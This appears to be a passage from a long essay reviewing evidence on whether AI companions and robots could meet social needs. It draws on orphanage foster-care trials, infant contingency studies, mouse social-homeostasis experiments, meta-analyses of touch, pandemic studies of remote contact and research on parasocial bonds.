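*Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that at nearly 19, the usual-care group had the practical and social skills of an average person aged 12.5, compared with 15.2 for the foster group. In *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, Mens, Jopling and colleagues (2026) expected foster care to have improved physical health. But in the most recent follow-up, at an average age of 22.6, the foster group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group, and no clear advantage in blood pressure or blood sugar.

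Rapid catch-up growth after early deprivation may explain the extra weight. The finding shows that good care does not improve every outcome. Foster care also had no clear benefit for depression or friendships at age 12 in *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018).

### What were the institutions missing?

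Moving to a foster family changed almost everything in a child's life at once. In the institutions, each carer looked after about 12 children. The children ate, slept and used the toilet on a common schedule, had little to look at or play with, and were rarely spoken to. Staff changed with the shifts and were not supposed to become fond of particular children. A foster child gained a steady adult, individual attention, conversation and toys, and perhaps better food and a better school. The trial shows that these changes together helped, but not how much each one contributed.

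Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care in early childhood statistically accounted for 49% of foster care's effect on IQ at 18, and secure attachment for 71%. (The two overlap, since good care makes children more secure.) Height, weight, head size and motor skills did not account for the effect, which makes nutrition a less likely explanation. But the observers' measure of good care combined warmth and sensitivity with how much the carer stimulated the child's development, so it doesn't separate affection from stimulation.

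Improvements inside institutions are informative because they change fewer things. Garcia Quiroga and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2015), in *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, describe a Romanian pilot unit where fewer adults looked after each child, and the children showed fewer signs of attachment disorder than those in an ordinary unit. An orphanage in St Petersburg made its groups smaller, changed carers less often and trained them to respond to children's emotions, and the children improved in many areas of development. A study in five poorer countries found no difference in health, growth or thinking between orphans in institutions and those living in the community.

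These results suggest that children need a few familiar adults who pay attention to them more than they need a parent or a private home. Many people other than parents could therefore provide this care, but the studies don't show whether a machine could, because every carer in them was a person.

### Responses timed to the child's signals

The missing ingredient may be contingency, meaning that the carer responds to what the infant has just done. A baby whimpers and someone picks him up, or he makes a noise and someone copies it. Sheridan and colleagues argue that these exchanges teach infants that their own actions bring rewards, and that infants in institutions have far fewer such exchanges. At 12, the Bucharest children played a game in which faster reactions won stars. Children in the foster group became more accurate when more stars were at stake, as did children from ordinary families,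 while those in the usual-care group improved less. The result fits the theory, although foster homes also offered more rewards of every kind.

The still-face procedure, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978, takes a few minutes and tests how babies react when their mother stops responding to them. The mother plays with her baby as usual, then looks at the baby with a blank face and doesn't react, and then resumes playing. During the blank phase, babies of a few months typically smile and babble to get her to respond, then look away and often become upset. Since she is still there, they must have been enjoying more than her physical presence.

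However, a blank face might upset a baby simply because it is strange. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen (1985) avoided this problem by letting mothers and very young babies interact over live video. They then replayed the mother's earlier, happy behaviour, so she looked as friendly as before but was no longer responding to the baby. The babies became unhappy. The sample was tiny, and Philippe Rochat and colleagues (1998) later failed to replicate the effect, so it isn't clear how early babies detect the difference.

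Contingency also seems to matter for learning. Towards the end of their first year, infants become worse at distinguishing speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), Mandarin speakers read to and played with nine-month-old American infants in 12 sessions of about 25 minutes. Afterwards, the infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as infants in Taiwan could. Infants who instead watched or listened to recordings of the same speakers with the same books and toys showed no learning on the test.

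A live speaker differs from a recording in at least two ways: she is in the room, and she reacts to the child. This experiment, which people often cite as proof that babies need a live human, did not separate the two. Video calls do, because the speaker can react without being in the room. In *Skype Me!*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) taught new verbs to 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. Some learned from a person in the room, some from a person on a video call, and some from a recording of a call with a different child, so the speaker's pauses and replies came at the wrong moments. The children learned the verbs in person and on the live call, but not from the recording.

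Younger children also benefit from video calls. In *Baby FaceTime*, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave children aged 12 to 25 months a week of either live calls or recordings. Only the children who had live calls came to recognise and prefer the person on the screen, and only the oldest of them learned more new words. For a two-year-old learning verbs, then, well-timed responses can make up for physical absence. Comforting a crying baby is different, because a caller can't pick the baby up.

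### Machines that respond

If much of what infants respond to in a partner is timing, software is a more plausible partner than a recording, because it can react to what they do. Infants can take to even very simple machines that respond to them. In an experiment by John Watson and Craig Ramey (1972), eight-week-old babies could turn a mobile above their cot by pressing their head on the pillow. After a few days they were smiling and cooing at it. Babies whose mobile turned regardless of what they did smiled and cooed much less.

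Older children treat responsive machines as sources of knowledge. In *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants* (Breazeal et al., 2016), children aged 3 to 5 met two robots that told them about unfamiliar animals. The children remembered what the robots said and paid more attention to the robot whose movements were better timed to their own behaviour.

The most important test of whether software can replace a person is how it compares with a person doing the same job. Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension*, randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to hear a story from an adult or from a talking program. In each case, some children also answered questions during the story. The questions improved children's understanding of the story about as much when the program asked them as when the adult did. The program was far more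 limited than today's chatbots, so the study may underestimate what software can now do.

This is good evidence against the claim that substitutes give no benefit, but it covers one narrow skill over one short session. Success at one part of a carer's job is little reason to expect success at the rest. A child can follow a story with a partner she wouldn't run to after a nightmare. Frightened monkeys, by contrast, did run to the cloth mother, but it taught them nothing about living with other monkeys.

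### From orphanages to AI companions

Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* uses the Romanian orphanages to argue that human connection is essential to brain development, and supports a recommendation that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. But the orphanages lacked stimulation, stable carers and individual attention all at once. Their effects show that severe deprivation harms children, without showing which of the missing things has to come from a human being.

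The comparison is also a poor fit for most children who use AI. A ten-year-old who chats to a bot after dinner with her parents is not in an institution with 12 children to a carer. The orphanage evidence would apply to her only if the bot replaced most of the time and attention people now give her. It is more relevant to a toddler whose parents leave him with a talking toy for most of the day.

Every carer known to have raised a healthy child was human. Nobody has shown that a machine can do it, and the gaps in the orphanage evidence don't suggest that one could. In *Foster Care May Curb Mental Health Problems of Institutionalized Children*, Larkin quotes the Bucharest researcher Mark Wade, who said that "there really is no replacement" for what a primary caregiver gives. Wade listed emotional support, responsiveness, attunement, help suited to the child's level and one-to-one stimulation.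 Software already supplies some of the last two, and it can give a child unlimited one-to-one attention. Whether it can supply the others to an infant is unknown. The Bucharest results on broken placements also suggest that a carer should still be there in ten years, and few software products last that long without major changes.

A trial of artificial carers could in principle settle this, but no ethics committee should allow it. Researchers generally accept a trial only when experts are unsure which group will do better. Nelson could argue that this was true in Bucharest, where many local officials favoured institutions, and his trial moved children into foster care, which other research had favoured. A trial of artificial carers would deprive infants of care that is known to work, and if it failed, the harm might last for decades.

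The lack of evidence therefore can't count heavily against machines' ability to care for infants, since nobody could have collected it. It is still a strong reason not to use them as an infant's main carer, because parents and governments have to act before the science is complete and a mistake would do great harm. A milder trial might be acceptable, in which researchers add a responsive device to an understaffed children's home without reducing the hours of human care, and measure the children's language and attachment. Even then, someone would reasonably ask why the money wasn't spent on another member of staff.

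### Teenagers and the practice of social skills

Social development continues after age three, and the Bucharest trial offers some evidence on what happens later. In *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025) asked 16-year-olds to tell stories from prompts about events such as a bad maths test. The researchers scored how far the people in each story noticed the trouble and helped. Early assignment to foster care made no clear difference to the scores. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 predicted them better than care before age five did, which supports the view that children keep revising what they expect from others.

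Good family care also seems to help teenagers cope with stressful events, such as the death of a relative. Wade, Zeanah and colleagues (2019) found in *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* that children in the usual-care group who had been through more such events by age 12 had more behaviour problems at 16. They found no such link in the foster group.

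Neither finding involves friends of the same age, who teach things that adults can't. A classmate may stop speaking to someone over a rude remark that a parent would usually forgive. Teenagers have to learn to notice when someone is bored or hurt, to apologise, to accept being turned down, and to listen patiently to a friend's dull stories because the friend listens to theirs. Harlow's monkey experiments also suggest that peers provide something parents can't, since play with peers prevented harm that a comforting mother figure had not.

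An AI companion offers practice at some of this. A shy boy could rehearse asking someone to a party and get advice on how different versions might sound. That could make him more willing to do it. But a companion that is always available and never takes offence gives him no reason to notice its mood or wait his turn. If he comes to expect the same from people, the rehearsal could make real friendships harder. Designers could build companions that act bored or object to rudeness, though users might well choose more agreeable ones.

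The evidence that face-to-face practice matters is fairly thin. Uhls and colleagues (2014) studied 51 American children, mostly aged 11 to 13, who spent five days at an outdoor camp without screens. They improved more at reading emotions from faces and gestures than 54 similar children who kept to their normal routines. The study did not assign children to the groups at random, and camp differs from home in many ways besides the lack of screens. Because the camp removed all screens, the study also can't show whether talking with an AI affects children differently from watching videos alone.

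Much of the current alarm about teenagers concerns harmful conversations with AI companions. Researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, posed as 14-year-olds on Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Brookings reports that with very little prompting the chatbots engaged in conversations that could harm a young person's mental health, and that Common Sense Media then advised against companions for anyone under 18. This is a strong reason to keep teenagers off those products until they are safer, but it doesn't show whether a companion that avoided such conversations would stunt a teenager's social skills. Testing that would mean following teenagers for several years and asking their classmates and teachers, as well as the teenagers themselves, how well they get on with other people.

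## How much depends on touch and physical presence?

Most AI companions reach their users only through a screen or a speaker, so, like a sister on the telephone, they can't hug anyone or sit beside them. If people need touch or physical presence, neither a chatbot nor a phone call would meet that need, however good the conversation. Studies of touch and of long-distance contact between people therefore help separate what an AI companion lacks because it is artificial from what it lacks because it is remote.

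### Is the need for company like hunger?

Social homeostasis is the idea that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food intake. When an animal is alone, an unpleasant need for company builds up and drives it to look for others. Contact satisfies the need, and the animal loses interest for a while. Baumeister and Leary also thought the need to belong could be satiated, but they had lasting bonds in mind, while most research on social homeostasis covers hours or days.

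If the analogy with hunger holds, it matters which signals the brain uses to measure company. Hunger depends partly on how full the stomach is, so a large glass of water can dull it for a while without providing any calories. Something that imitated the brain's signal for company might likewise remove the wish for company without providing all its benefits.

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) looked for that signal in mice. They separated adult females from the sisters they lived with, kept them alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent interacting with its sister, an effect called social rebound. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days. Isolated mice were no more anxious than others and no more interested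 in objects, so the rebound seems to reflect a need for company in particular. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* also reports a rebound in mice that faded as contact continued.

Liu and colleagues then recorded neurons in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sleep. They found one group that was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet soon after a companion arrived. A second group was silent during isolation and became active at the reunion.

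To test whether these neurons influence behaviour, the researchers altered them so that light could switch them on or off. Switching on the "isolation" neurons made mice seek company even if they had been living in a group. The mice also avoided the place where this happened, which suggests that the activity feels bad. Switching the neurons off made isolated mice less eager for company.

Switching on the "reunion" neurons also reduced the rebound, but mice liked the place where this was done. Some of these neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons, and about 80% of them are of a type that inhibits other cells, so contact probably turns off the need for company through this connection. Blocking the reunion neurons did not make mice interact for longer, which fits this explanation less well. Perhaps the blocking reached only some of the cells, or the brain has other ways of registering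 that the mouse has had enough company.

### The divider and the cloth tunnel

The next experiments tested which senses mice use to detect company. Liu and colleagues separated some mice from their sisters with a perforated divider, which let sounds and smells through but prevented touch. After three days, these mice showed about as much rebound as mice that had lived entirely alone. Blind and sighted mice of the same strain had similar rebounds, so sight made little difference. Mice that could not detect certain pheromones also behaved normally. But when the researchers gave mice a drug that dulls the sense of touch, they interacted for longer, as if each minute of contact satisfied them less.

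In the last experiment, inspired by Harlow's cloth mother, the researchers offered mice two tunnels, one bare and one lined with soft cloth. Mice that had spent a day alone preferred the cloth tunnel, while mice living in a group had no preference. Running through the cloth tunnel 30 times reduced rebound in isolated mice, but running through the bare tunnel made no difference. The cloth quietened more than 90% of the recorded isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons.

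So the mice needed touch, and hearing and smelling their sisters could not make up for its absence, which supports the view that remote contact is not enough. But the touch did not have to come from another mouse. A piece of cloth supplied some of what they were missing, which is evidence against the view that only a living partner can help.

But the rebound measures how much company a mouse still wants. It can't show whether the cloth gave the mouse what it needed or, like the glass of water, only reduced the desire. Harlow's monkeys clung to their cloth mothers and still grew up disturbed. Similarly, an AI companion might leave its user content to stay in for the evening without giving them what they need.

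All six mouse strains that Liu and colleagues tested showed a rebound, but it ranged from weak to strong, and the divider experiment used the strain with the strongest. Mice of another common laboratory strain had a smaller rebound and no preference for the cloth tunnel, even after a longer time alone. The researchers suggest that the lack of preference may explain the smaller rebound, or that touch contributes less to social need in that strain.

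If touch matters to different degrees in two strains of mouse, we can't assume it plays the same part in humans. The experiments also used only females. A squeak through a divider conveys far less than a phone call, in which a friend can ask about a job interview and remember the answer. People can also feel lonely in company, like the student who eats with her four flatmates, and a system that registered only touch would not explain that.

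### Isolating people for a day

Experiments on people partly support the comparison with hunger. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* describes a study in which people's midbrains responded to social images after a day alone much as they did to food after fasting. The response to social images was weaker in people who were often lonely, so long-term loneliness may reduce the drive that would help someone end it.

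In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) asked 30 young women to spend eight hours in a comfortable laboratory room on each of three days. On one day they had meals and four half-hour video or audio calls with friends and family. On another they had meals but no calls, and on the third they had calls but no meals. A day without calls left them lonelier, more eager for company and more tired. A day without food made them similarly tired, but neither raised the stress hormone cortisol.

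The day with both meals and calls is the most relevant to remote contact. Meals kept hunger from rising that day, but loneliness still rose by about 1.2 points an hour on a 100-point scale, compared with 3 points an hour on the day without calls. Two hours of conversation with people the women knew well therefore slowed the growth of loneliness by more than half but did not stop it. The women may have needed someone in the room, or they may have needed more calls. It is unclear which, because the experiment had no day with a visitor.

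Outside the laboratory, the comparison with hunger was weaker. Stijovic and colleagues also followed 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown. On days without any social interaction, people felt lonelier but wanted company slightly less than on other days. The researchers suggest that loneliness can make other people seem threatening. People may also have avoided company on days when they didn't feel like talking.

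Results in teenagers were also mixed. In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025), 40 people aged 16 to 19 spent up to four hours alone twice, once without devices and once with their phones and laptops. They did not report a greater craving for company on either occasion. But after the session without devices, they were quicker to accept hard tasks for rewards, especially large rewards that came with pictures of people socialising.

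When they had their phones, the teenagers spent about half the time in contact with others, mostly by text message. Loneliness rose by 0.63 standard deviations with phones and by 1.04 without them. Positive mood fell by 0.74 standard deviations in both cases. Phones greatly reduced boredom, so some of the relief from loneliness may have come from having something to do.

### Does touch have to come from a person?

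Many people missed touch during the pandemic. *Affective touch perception and longing for touch during the COVID-19 pandemic* asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much touch they wanted, where 5 meant they already had the right amount. The average answer was 7.7.

*A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health* (Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether a machine could supply some of that touch. It combines 137 studies that compared touch with no touch. Most of the adults received massages, and most of the newborns were held against a parent's bare skin. The overall benefit was 0.52 standard deviations for adults and 0.56 for newborns. In adults, touch helped most with pain, anxiety and depression.

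The table compares the benefits of touch by people with those of touch by objects or robots. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome in adults | Touch by a person | Touch by an object or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 0.51 (0.38 to 0.64) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.88) |
| Mental health | 0.58 (0.43 to 0.73) | 0.34 (0.19 to 0.49) |

Touch from objects and robots worked about as well as human touch for physical outcomes, such as blood pressure and pain. It also improved mental outcomes, but by less than human touch did. The average person touched by a human did better on these outcomes than about 72% of the comparison group, compared with about 63% for objects and robots.

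Packheiser and colleagues suspected that the difference came from skin contact, which objects can't provide. To test this, they looked only at studies of human touch. The mental benefit was 0.41 standard deviations larger with skin contact than without it. That is a big difference, but very few of these studies avoided skin contact, so the margin of error was wide enough to just include zero. If the explanation is right, better artificial skin might close some of the gap.

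For adults, the benefit of touch doesn't seem to depend on how close they are to the person touching them. They benefited about as much from the touch of a health professional (effect size 0.50) as from that of a partner, relative or friend (0.51). Professionals may give better massages, though, which could hide a benefit of closeness. Newborns benefited more from a parent's touch (0.69) than from a health professional's (0.39).

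The comparison between people and machines warrants caution. Only about 14 of the 85 adult studies used objects or robots, and most comparisons were between studies that differed in their patients and treatments. The gap in mental health barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers ran many tests, so it could be a false positive.

Blinding was also impossible, because people know whether someone is massaging them. Patients who expect a massage to cheer them up may report a better mood for that reason alone. If they expect more from a person than from a machine, that expectation could produce the gap in mental health benefits even if the touch itself were the same. The gap would still matter to users today, but it might shrink as people get used to robots.

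Smaller studies also tended to report larger benefits, a sign of publication bias, so the true effects of touch are probably somewhat lower than the averages. The researchers included only effects measured soon after a session, which typically lasted 20 minutes. A massage that lifts someone's mood may do nothing for their loneliness hours later.

Evidence on loneliness itself is thinner. *An investigation of simulated and real touch on feelings of loneliness* (Gray and Roberts, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which an experimenter rubbed oil into some participants' hands while others applied it themselves. Single people felt less neglected if the experimenter had applied the oil. In Gray and Roberts's own survey, people who often touched their partner were less lonely, and those who rarely did were about as lonely as single people. But the survey included only about 30 people in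 relationships, and some may have touched their partner less because the relationship was unhappy.

### Meeting, calling and texting

The pandemic forced millions of people to replace visits with calls and messages. Stieger, Lewetz and Willinger (2023), in *Face-to-face more important than digital communication for mental health during the pandemic*, followed 411 people in German-speaking countries during lockdowns. Every evening for four weeks, participants reported their mental health and how long they had spent on each kind of communication. The table shows the standardised associations between mental health and time spent on each kind.

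| Kind of contact | Days when a person had more than usual | People who generally had more |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Video | 0.04 | 0.09 (could be chance) |
| Text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Telephone | 0.02 (could be chance) | 0.03 (could be chance) |

In-person contact had by far the strongest link with good mental health, but people may talk more on days when they already feel well. Participants also averaged about five hours a day of face-to-face conversation, presumably much of it with people they lived with, while the researchers think many of the video calls were for work. So to some extent the study compared conversations at home with work calls. Among single people who lived alone, face-to-face contact still had the strongest link with good mental health, but telephone calls were also linked to it.

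Other pandemic studies have consistent findings on in-person contact but mixed findings on remote contact. In the cross-national survey *Digital contact does not promote wellbeing, but face-to-face contact does*, only face-to-face contact was associated with higher wellbeing. *Call me maybe* found that people felt more connected if they had more contact in person or by telephone, but not by video or instant message. *Remote Communication and Loneliness During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that, among people who had stopped seeing their friends, loneliness was 18% less common in those who kept in touch remotely. Text messages and voice calls were both linked to less loneliness, but video calls were not.

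If remote contact falls short because people can't see each other's faces and gestures, video should have done better than it did. What people use a medium for may matter more than how much of the other person it shows. Telephone calls carry less information than video calls, but they are usually private conversations between two people, whereas video calls often involve groups.

Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day Social Interactions Online and Offline*, made a fairer comparison. They asked 216 young adults in Spain about 5,116 interactions soon after each one. Participants felt just as valued in digital conversations as in face-to-face ones, but they were lonelier after the digital ones, by 0.69 points against an average score of 2.74, and their mood was lower. The results were similar when the researchers accounted for how people had felt earlier and when they left out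 text messages and social media.

So something other than the quality of the conversation seems to make the difference. It could be physical presence during the conversation, or it could be whether people still have company when they report how lonely they feel. Someone who has just hung up the phone is often alone, while someone who has just talked to a friend over lunch may still be with that friend.

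The researchers found no such difference in a second group, of 22 people in the Netherlands. Most lived in a different country from their families, and they tended to be closer to the people they talked to digitally than to those they talked to in person. A call to their mother may do them as much good as a chat in person with a classmate, even if a visit from her would do more.

### How much can a voice on the telephone do?

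Trials provide better evidence than surveys that remote contact can help. In *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 240 adults who received home-delivered meals in Texas to four weeks of telephone calls or to no calls. The participants' average age was 69, and more than half lived alone. The callers, aged 17 to 23, had about two hours of training. They called two to five times a week, usually aiming for less than ten minutes, and asked about whatever the person wanted to discuss.

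On the three-item UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, average loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among people who received calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who didn't, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations. Depression and anxiety also improved. However, a second loneliness scale showed a smaller difference that could have been due to chance. Everyone also knew whether they were receiving calls.

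The callers were strangers whom the participants could neither see nor touch, so short remote conversations can relieve loneliness even between people who have never met in person. The calls did not reduce isolation on a scale that measures ties to family and friends. But they did provide some of the protection that comes from other people noticing problems, because the callers passed on 34 concerns about matters such as safety, food or money to the charity that delivered the meals.

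What callers do also matters. *Layperson-Delivered Telephone-Based Behavioral Activation Among Low-Income Older Adults During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports a trial of 1,151 lonely older people who lived alone in poverty. Each received four weeks of telephone calls offering friendly conversation, mindfulness training or behavioural activation, which helps people plan rewarding activities. Three months later, those in the two structured programmes were less lonely than those who received friendly conversation. All three groups were contacted by telephone, so the content of the calls must have made the difference.

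Adding video or a gesture to a call may do less. In Gray and Roberts's experiment, 60 people had an informal online conversation with a researcher by audio, by video, or by video with a "virtual high-five" at the end. Loneliness scores fell after the call, and neither the video nor the high-five made a detectable difference. But the study was too small to detect modest differences, and a virtual high-five is a poor imitation of touch. The study also had no group without a call, so some of the fall may have come from answering the same questionnaire twice.

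### Remote or artificial?

A friend in the same room differs from an AI companion in being both human and physically present, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each difference matters. Suppose an evening with a friend lowered someone's loneliness by 10 points, a telephone call with that friend lowered it by 7, and a conversation with an AI voice companion lowered it by 5. The AI would fall 5 points short of the visit, 3 points because of distance and 2 because it is artificial. To measure the effect of artificiality alone, researchers should compare a chatbot with a person who is texting, and a voice companion with a person on the telephone.

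This also means that some common objections to AI companions apply to remote contact in general. A chatbot can't hold a grieving widow's hand, but neither can her son in Australia, and few people would tell her to stop ringing him. But her son can fly over to see her. Stijovic and colleagues found that during lockdown, a day without social interaction lowered the energy of people who lived alone but not of people who lived with others. They suggest that knowing someone is there if needed may help. A friend's call may therefore be valuable partly because the friend could turn up in person, which a chatbot can't do.

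### What robots can add

A robot can provide touch and a physical presence, which a chatbot can't. Pleasant touch is the easier of the two to produce. Some nerve fibres in human skin respond best to slow, gentle strokes at skin temperature, and Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues (2020) report in *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction* that healthy people find such strokes about as pleasant from a machine as from a hand. HuggieBot, a research robot built by Alexis Block and colleagues, has a soft, heated body, adjusts its arms to the person it hugs, and responds to pats and squeezes.

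Artificial touch can also accompany a human voice. Hidenobu Sumioka and colleagues (2013) had people talk to a distant partner for 15 minutes, either on an ordinary telephone or while hugging a person-shaped cushion with a phone inside. Cortisol fell more in those who hugged the cushion. The cushion made up for some of the missing physical contact, but participants were still talking to a person.

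Robots have not yet matched the mental benefits of human touch, and how the touch feels is probably not the only reason. Eckstein and colleagues describe a study in which women found it more relaxing to hold a close friend's hand than a rubber one, though this may be partly because a rubber hand is cold and limp. They propose that touch calms people by signalling safety. Packheiser and colleagues likewise suggest that robots may need to be better social partners as well as have better skin. Their review covered studies only up to October 2022, before robot makers could use today's conversational AI, so it can't show how people would respond to a robot that hugged them and talked with them about their day.

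If touch does work as a signal of safety, its effect should depend partly on what else the one giving it can do. A hand on the shoulder before an operation may be reassuring because the person will be there afterwards to question the surgeons and drive the patient home. A robot that could only hug would provide the sensation without that assurance. One that could also call for help, fetch medicine or steady someone on the stairs would give its user more reason to feel safe.

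## Do bonds with media figures and pets meet social needs?

People have long been attached to newsreaders, characters in novels, dogs, and others who can't love them back as a friend would. If these bonds meet social needs, an AI companion might meet them too, even though it can't fully reciprocate.

### From the Lonesome Gal to social surrogacy

In 1956 the American social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how radio and television hosts chatted to their audiences as if to friends, and how listeners came to feel they knew the host. They called this "parasocial interaction". One example was the Lonesome Gal, a radio host who spoke to each listener as if he were her boyfriend. Horton and Wohl thought that for most people such bonds added to an ordinary social life, and they worried mainly about cases where the bond replaced one. Researchers now use "parasocial interaction"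 only for what happens during a programme, and call a lasting bond a "parasocial relationship".

In *Social surrogacy*, Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) proposed that a bond with the people in a favourite television programme can provide the experience of belonging. They tested this "social surrogacy hypothesis" in four studies. In the first, 701 students said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In the second, 102 students wrote essays, some designed to arouse the need to belong. The students who wrote those essays then wrote more than the others about a favourite programme, but not about other programmes.

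The third and fourth studies come closer to measuring a benefit. Thinking about a threat to a close relationship usually lowers people's mood and self-esteem and makes them feel rejected. In the third study, which had 116 participants, thinking about a favourite programme protected against these effects, while thinking about another programme did not. In the fourth, 222 people wrote about a favourite programme, what they watch when nothing else is on, or an academic success. Those who wrote about the favourite programme thought of words related to rejection less readily than the others did.

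These results show that a favourite programme can comfort people, but not that the comfort comes from company. People also enjoy their favourite programmes more than the ones they watch because nothing better is on, and that enjoyment may explain the comfort. The essay about academic success partly addresses this, since it also recalls something pleasant. The experiments also measured effects only within minutes. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) reports that the researchers left open whether a favourite programme fulfils the need to belong or only suppresses it. The same doubt applied to the isolated mice that wanted less company after running through a cloth tunnel.

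A later experiment with video games found no benefit. *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?* describes how 359 players wrote about a time when someone close had rejected them. About half then wrote about a game with a story and characters, such as Zelda, and the rest about a game without them, such as Tetris. Average belonging scores afterwards were 6.37 and 6.27, close enough to rule out a difference of 0.35 standard deviations or more. However, players in the second group felt no less belonging at the end than they had at the start. The effect of recalling the rejection may have worn off by then, leaving no lost belonging for the game characters to restore.

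### What people believe about these bonds

In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) asked 3,085 participants across three studies to compare media figures with people they knew. In the first study, 1,688 YouTube viewers each named someone they were close to, an acquaintance, a YouTube creator they felt they knew well, and one they knew less well. They rated how effective each was at meeting emotional needs, such as cheering them up when they were sad. People close to them came first, followed by the creator they felt they knew well, the acquaintance, and the creator they knew less well. The second study found the same order among 501 British and American adults, some of whom rated celebrities or fictional characters instead of YouTubers.

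The researchers measured viewers' beliefs, and didn't check whether viewers actually cheered up more after watching a video than after talking to an acquaintance. Acquaintances were also a weak comparison, because the researchers defined them as people the participant would be unlikely to confide in. The participants were more attached to media figures than most people are. YouTubers recruited the first group through their own videos, and the second study left out the 48% of people who had no strong parasocial relationship.

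The strangest results are the ratings of perceived responsiveness, which included how far each figure saw "the real me". Participants rated their favourite media figures about as high as acquaintances, even though a television character, unlike an acquaintance, knows nothing about them. Baumeister and Leary's theory requires only that people believe the other party cares, so perhaps some fans meet that condition even though the figure doesn't actually care about them. People may also give high ratings to anyone they like. In that case, a high score for an AI companion on the same questionnaire would be weak evidence that its users feel understood.

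### Better mood, but no less lonely

In *Feeling Better…but Also Less Lonely?*, Stein, Liebers and Faiss (2022) measured what people felt instead of what they expected to feel. They randomly assigned 151 German speakers to write about a favourite media character, write about a friend or relative they loved, or solve puzzles. Participants rated their loneliness and negative mood from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The table shows the average changes.

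| Task | Loneliness | Negative mood |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about a media character | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Writing about a friend or relative | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Solving puzzles | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The media character improved people's mood about as much as the friend did, but reduced loneliness no more than the puzzles. The friend's advantage on loneliness was 0.59 standard deviations. The evidence on mood is weaker, because the difference between the character and the puzzles was barely statistically significant, and failing to solve a riddle may have annoyed some people.

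Most participants were not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement, but this can't explain the whole result because writing about a friend did reduce loneliness in similar people. Lonelier participants also didn't gain more from writing about a character. A simpler explanation is that writing about a friend reminded people that they had one. Writing about Sherlock Holmes can improve someone's mood, but it gives them no new reason to think they are less isolated.

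The experiment tested thoughts about a character, and watching one might do more. Stein and colleagues suggest that imagining a friend may relieve loneliness in a way that imagining a media figure can't. Their participants also hadn't experienced a rejection just beforehand, unlike those in the third study by Derrick and colleagues. A favourite character might ease the pain of a recent rejection without reducing the loneliness someone already felt.

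### Are media figures a refuge for lonely people?

In *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) combined 120 studies from four decades and found no significant link between social deficiencies and parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with media figures. If media figures served as substitutes for friends, people who lacked friends should form stronger bonds with them. The researchers concluded that these relationships extend people's social lives rather than replace them.

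The lack of a correlation between loneliness and strong bonds with media figures is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks. If lonely people seek out media figures and the bond then makes them less lonely, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation in a survey taken at one moment. If the bonds relieved loneliness completely, the people who formed them would be no lonelier than anyone else, so such surveys can't distinguish a useless substitute from a good one. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) found that surveys made up 59% of the 281 studies published from 2016 to 2020. Long-term effects were among the main gaps, and only about 1% of the studies that recorded participants' characteristics focused on older adults.

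The average may also hide differences between lasting loneliness and a passing need. According to Stein and colleagues, the same meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.41 between parasocial experiences and more immediate social needs. They also describe Bradley Bond's survey of 166 people, conducted four times during the first spring of the pandemic. Those who kept strictly to social distancing were especially prone to intense parasocial experiences, whether or not they felt short of friends. Some newer results on loneliness also differ from the meta-analysis. *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale* (Eren Kurt, Bulut-Ateş and Doğanülkü, 2026) found that lonelier students had stronger parasocial relationships in a survey of 674 people in Turkey.

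People sometimes turn to media figures because they have spent too much time with people who hurt them. In *When Do Real-World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds*, Murray and colleagues (2025) analysed daily diaries from 2,794 British and American adults. Feeling hurt by people they knew predicted more time with favourite shows, books and celebrities the next day, but only if participants had also spent more time than usual with friends, partners or family. For example, a teenager who has quarrelled with her parents and can't leave the house may watch old episodes of *Friends* because the characters won't criticise her.

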